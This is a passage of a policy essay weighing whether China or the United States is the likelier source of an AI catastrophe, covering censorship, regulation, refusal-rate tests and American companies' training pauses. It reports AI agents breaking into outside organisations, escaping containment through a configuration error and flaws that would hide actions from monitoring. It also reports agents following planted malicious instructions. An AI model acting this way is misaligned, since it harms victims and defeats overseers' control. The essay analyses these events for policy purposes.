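Drexel and Kelley anticipate the objection that China regulates AI and trails the United States. They answer that China's rules mainly protect the Communist Party, and that Chinese companies can copy or steal advanced models and remove their safeguards. They also acknowledge that the United States faces a high risk of damaging failures because it leads in new capabilities.

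### The historical record

Other scholars link censorship to the size of a disaster. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy has had a major famine, partly because a free press reports hunger early. Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, notes that when Covid-19 struck, China had spent the years since SARS building a stronger system for detecting outbreaks.

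The record on engineering is more mixed. Drexel and Kelley also cite the collision of two high-speed trains near Wenzhou in July 2011, which killed at least 40 people. China Dialogue (2011) blamed the crash on impatience for results and a love of grandiose public projects, and warned that the nuclear industry was making the same mistake. But the government cut train speeds, and no collision on that scale became public over the next decade, even as the network grew several times over. A crash that deadly would be hard to hide. Chinese engineers and ministries can apparently learn from an accident even when the press cannot discuss it.

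Open societies also suffer from political amnesia, which Zhong (2021), in *Parallel Narratives*, describes as a danger to public health in both China and the United States. More than a million Americans died of Covid-19 even though their press was free to report on it. The examples of Chernobyl, SARS and Wuhan make authoritarian states look like the main danger, but the 2008 financial crisis began in American mortgage lending, and a financial meltdown is one of the AI catastrophes that CNAS fears most. China's record is more relevant to an engineered virus than to a market collapse.

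The comparison with epidemics is also limited because AI incidents can unfold faster. Cover-ups of epidemics have delayed responses by weeks, and a free press could have prevented much of that delay. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within days, before OpenAI knew about it, and openness cannot speed up the response to an attack that nobody has noticed.

### What silence can prove

The agent break-ins disclosed in 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all American companies. That counts against any claim that China is the only likely source, but it is weaker evidence of how the countries compare, because disclosure depends on openness. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese company had an equally serious incident. Hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 17% if the public would learn of such an incident four times in five, but only to about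 47% if the public would learn of it one time in ten.

An absence of reports is stronger evidence that no cross-border incident has occurred than that no domestic one has. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion five days before OpenAI acknowledged its part. If a Chinese company's agent broke into a bank in Singapore, the bank would have the evidence and Chinese censors could not remove it. An accident confined to a Chinese laboratory or power grid would be much easier to hide.

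American companies also had more opportunity for such incidents because their models are the most capable. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a CNAS report on Chinese AI, ranks China's leading systems behind those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Tang Jie, a founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, said early in 2026 that the gap might be widening.

### Rules and tests in China

Chinese law is stricter than American law in requiring developers to register public-facing AI products with the Cyberspace Administration and pass a security assessment before release. The US government's arrangement for testing advanced models is voluntary. Remler argues that the Chinese rules are a tool of political control. They require AI to "reflect socialist core values", and an official safety framework from 2025 lists challenges to the social order among the risks. Such an assessment may show whether a chatbot will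 discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but not whether an agent will break out of a test. However, it gives officials a way to stop a release, which they could also use for safety.

Chinese discussion of AI safety has changed since Drexel and Kelley wrote. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a significant shift over the previous two years in how China's AI community viewed safety. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call the new China AI Safety and Development Association a pivotal development for the governance of advanced AI in China, though it faces substantial domestic challenges. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk framework that covers both misuse and loss of control. An opinion article in Huanqiu (2026), the website of the state-run Global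 Times, warned of an AI "Chernobyl moment" and urged leading AI companies to publish standardized safety reports and let outsiders check them. Its writer, from a state think tank, thought the world worries too much about AI becoming conscious and too little about misuse.

Developers' published practices are weaker than these proposals. Remler found that the technical papers for leading Chinese models did not mention testing for biological risks, although Chinese regulations nominally require protections. American developers publish much more about their safety tests. Independent tests also found weak safeguards in Chinese models. CAISI, the U.S. federal testing office, found that agents running on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, were 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Tencent's models refused 98% of harmful biology questions,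 but later releases refused 6%. The rate for ByteDance's models fell from 96% to 7%. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the drop.

The sharp drop in refusals is the best evidence of a weak safety culture, because the companies either did not check their new models or released them despite what the checks showed. But Remler works for the think tank that published the original claim, CAISI belongs to a rival government, and the tests mostly compare open Chinese models with closed American ones. The tests also measure how easily a criminal could exploit a model, a different danger from the laboratory accident that Drexel and Kelley feared. Remler himself writes that uncontrolled autonomous behavior may not be unique to Chinese systems.

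### American conduct under pressure

In 2026 American institutions also put speed ahead of caution. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped the pledge in February and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. We would expect this in a race, since a company that is barely ahead loses the most by stopping.

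Many specialists are less comfortable with "imperfect alignment" than the Pentagon was in its January strategy. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing AI leadership.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about who sets the limits on a military model. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the department wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic insisted on contractual limits and said so publicly. On March 3 the secretary of war (formerly the defense secretary) barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two statutes. Alexandra Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and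 baseless'*, reported that in August a California judge rejected one of the two designations as "unlawful retaliation".

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on September 25. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The court found it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. It did not require proof that Anthropic meant any harm, though a dissenting judge would have. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, and found no connection to its public advocacy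 on safety. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November.

The case shows that a government can penalize a developer for keeping its limits, although an army also has a fair reason to avoid a tool that might not carry out an order. Remler says that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political space to refuse the Party. Anthropic refused, sued and won in one court. This difference between the two systems supports part of CNAS's claim.

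After the July break-in, American companies slowed down for a time. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. On September 12 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*).

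OpenAI paused training again that month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on October 1, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of agents that OpenAI had set to attack its own defenses found previously unknown flaws that let them escape. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research disclosed another weakness on October 22, which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. By then it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

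These pauses are evidence that companies sometimes slow down despite competition, at least after a public embarrassment. A victim spoke up, reporters and investigators followed, and the company changed its practice, a mechanism Drexel and Kelley would recognize. But the longest pauses lasted only weeks, the companies decided when to end them, and the correction came after outsiders had suffered the break-ins.

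### Outsized, but perhaps not likeliest

CNAS calls the likelihood of a Chinese origin "outsized", which could be true even if the United States were the likelier origin. Suppose American developers run ten dangerous systems, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, and 10% of those failures grow into catastrophes. China runs three, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure, and 15% of its failures grow into catastrophes. The expected number of catastrophes is then 0.010 a year for the United States and 0.009 for China. China's share is outsized because it has 23% of the systems and 47% of the expected catastrophes. If China also ran ten systems, its figure would rise to 0.030.

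The numbers are invented, but the structure is sound. The five conditions predict that American accidents will come earlier, because American companies have the strongest models and test them under pressure, and that more of these accidents will become public. They also predict that Chinese accidents will become more frequent as Chinese models catch up, and will last longer where delay does serious harm, as with a pathogen or a power grid. China has some advantages in resilience, including an emergency plan that already covers AI incidents and a state that can mobilize quickly once it admits a problem.

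Where an accident "originates" is also ambiguous. If a gang in Europe used a downloaded Chinese model to attack a hospital, the model's developer would be Chinese, but the gang would have decided to attack, and censorship and crisis management in Beijing would have had little to do with the result.

It is still unclear whether the cause is China's political system or the race itself. The two explanations predict different things.

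| Observation | If China's political system is the main cause | If racing is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American companies trail the leader by the same distance | The Chinese company tests less and hides more | Both cut about the same corners |
| China takes the lead | Its safety record stays poor | Its developers grow more careful, and American ones less so |
| Chinese AI in fields with little rivalry, such as city traffic control | Accidents are common and hidden there too | Accidents are fewer there |
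| Both countries slow down | Chinese accidents and cover-ups continue | Accidents fall in both |

Evaluators could test the comparison in the first row now by running the same tests on open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on the day each is released. Meta and xAI were the companies that balked at the European Union's code of practice, which hints that trailing American companies resist scrutiny. Testing the comparisons in the other rows will require further events or better information from inside China.

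A race does not force a country to lower its standards. Khlaaf and Myers West note that the United States set its strict risk limits for nuclear technology while trying to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. Chatham House (2026) finds that Washington and Beijing now both put national advantage before cooperation, and advises governments to prepare for an AI crisis because reaching agreement before one occurs is close to impossible.

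Calling China the likeliest origin of an AI catastrophe can make agreement harder. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security center at a leading Beijing university, argues that countries now compete over how to define AI risk, which would explain why shared warnings produce so little joint action. Two years before the primer, a CNAS (2022) commentary treated AI accidents as a danger that the United States and China should work together to reduce. If the primer is right about Chinese secrecy, Americans especially need incident reports from China, but Chinese officials are less likely to share them with people who would use each one as proof that China is the problem.
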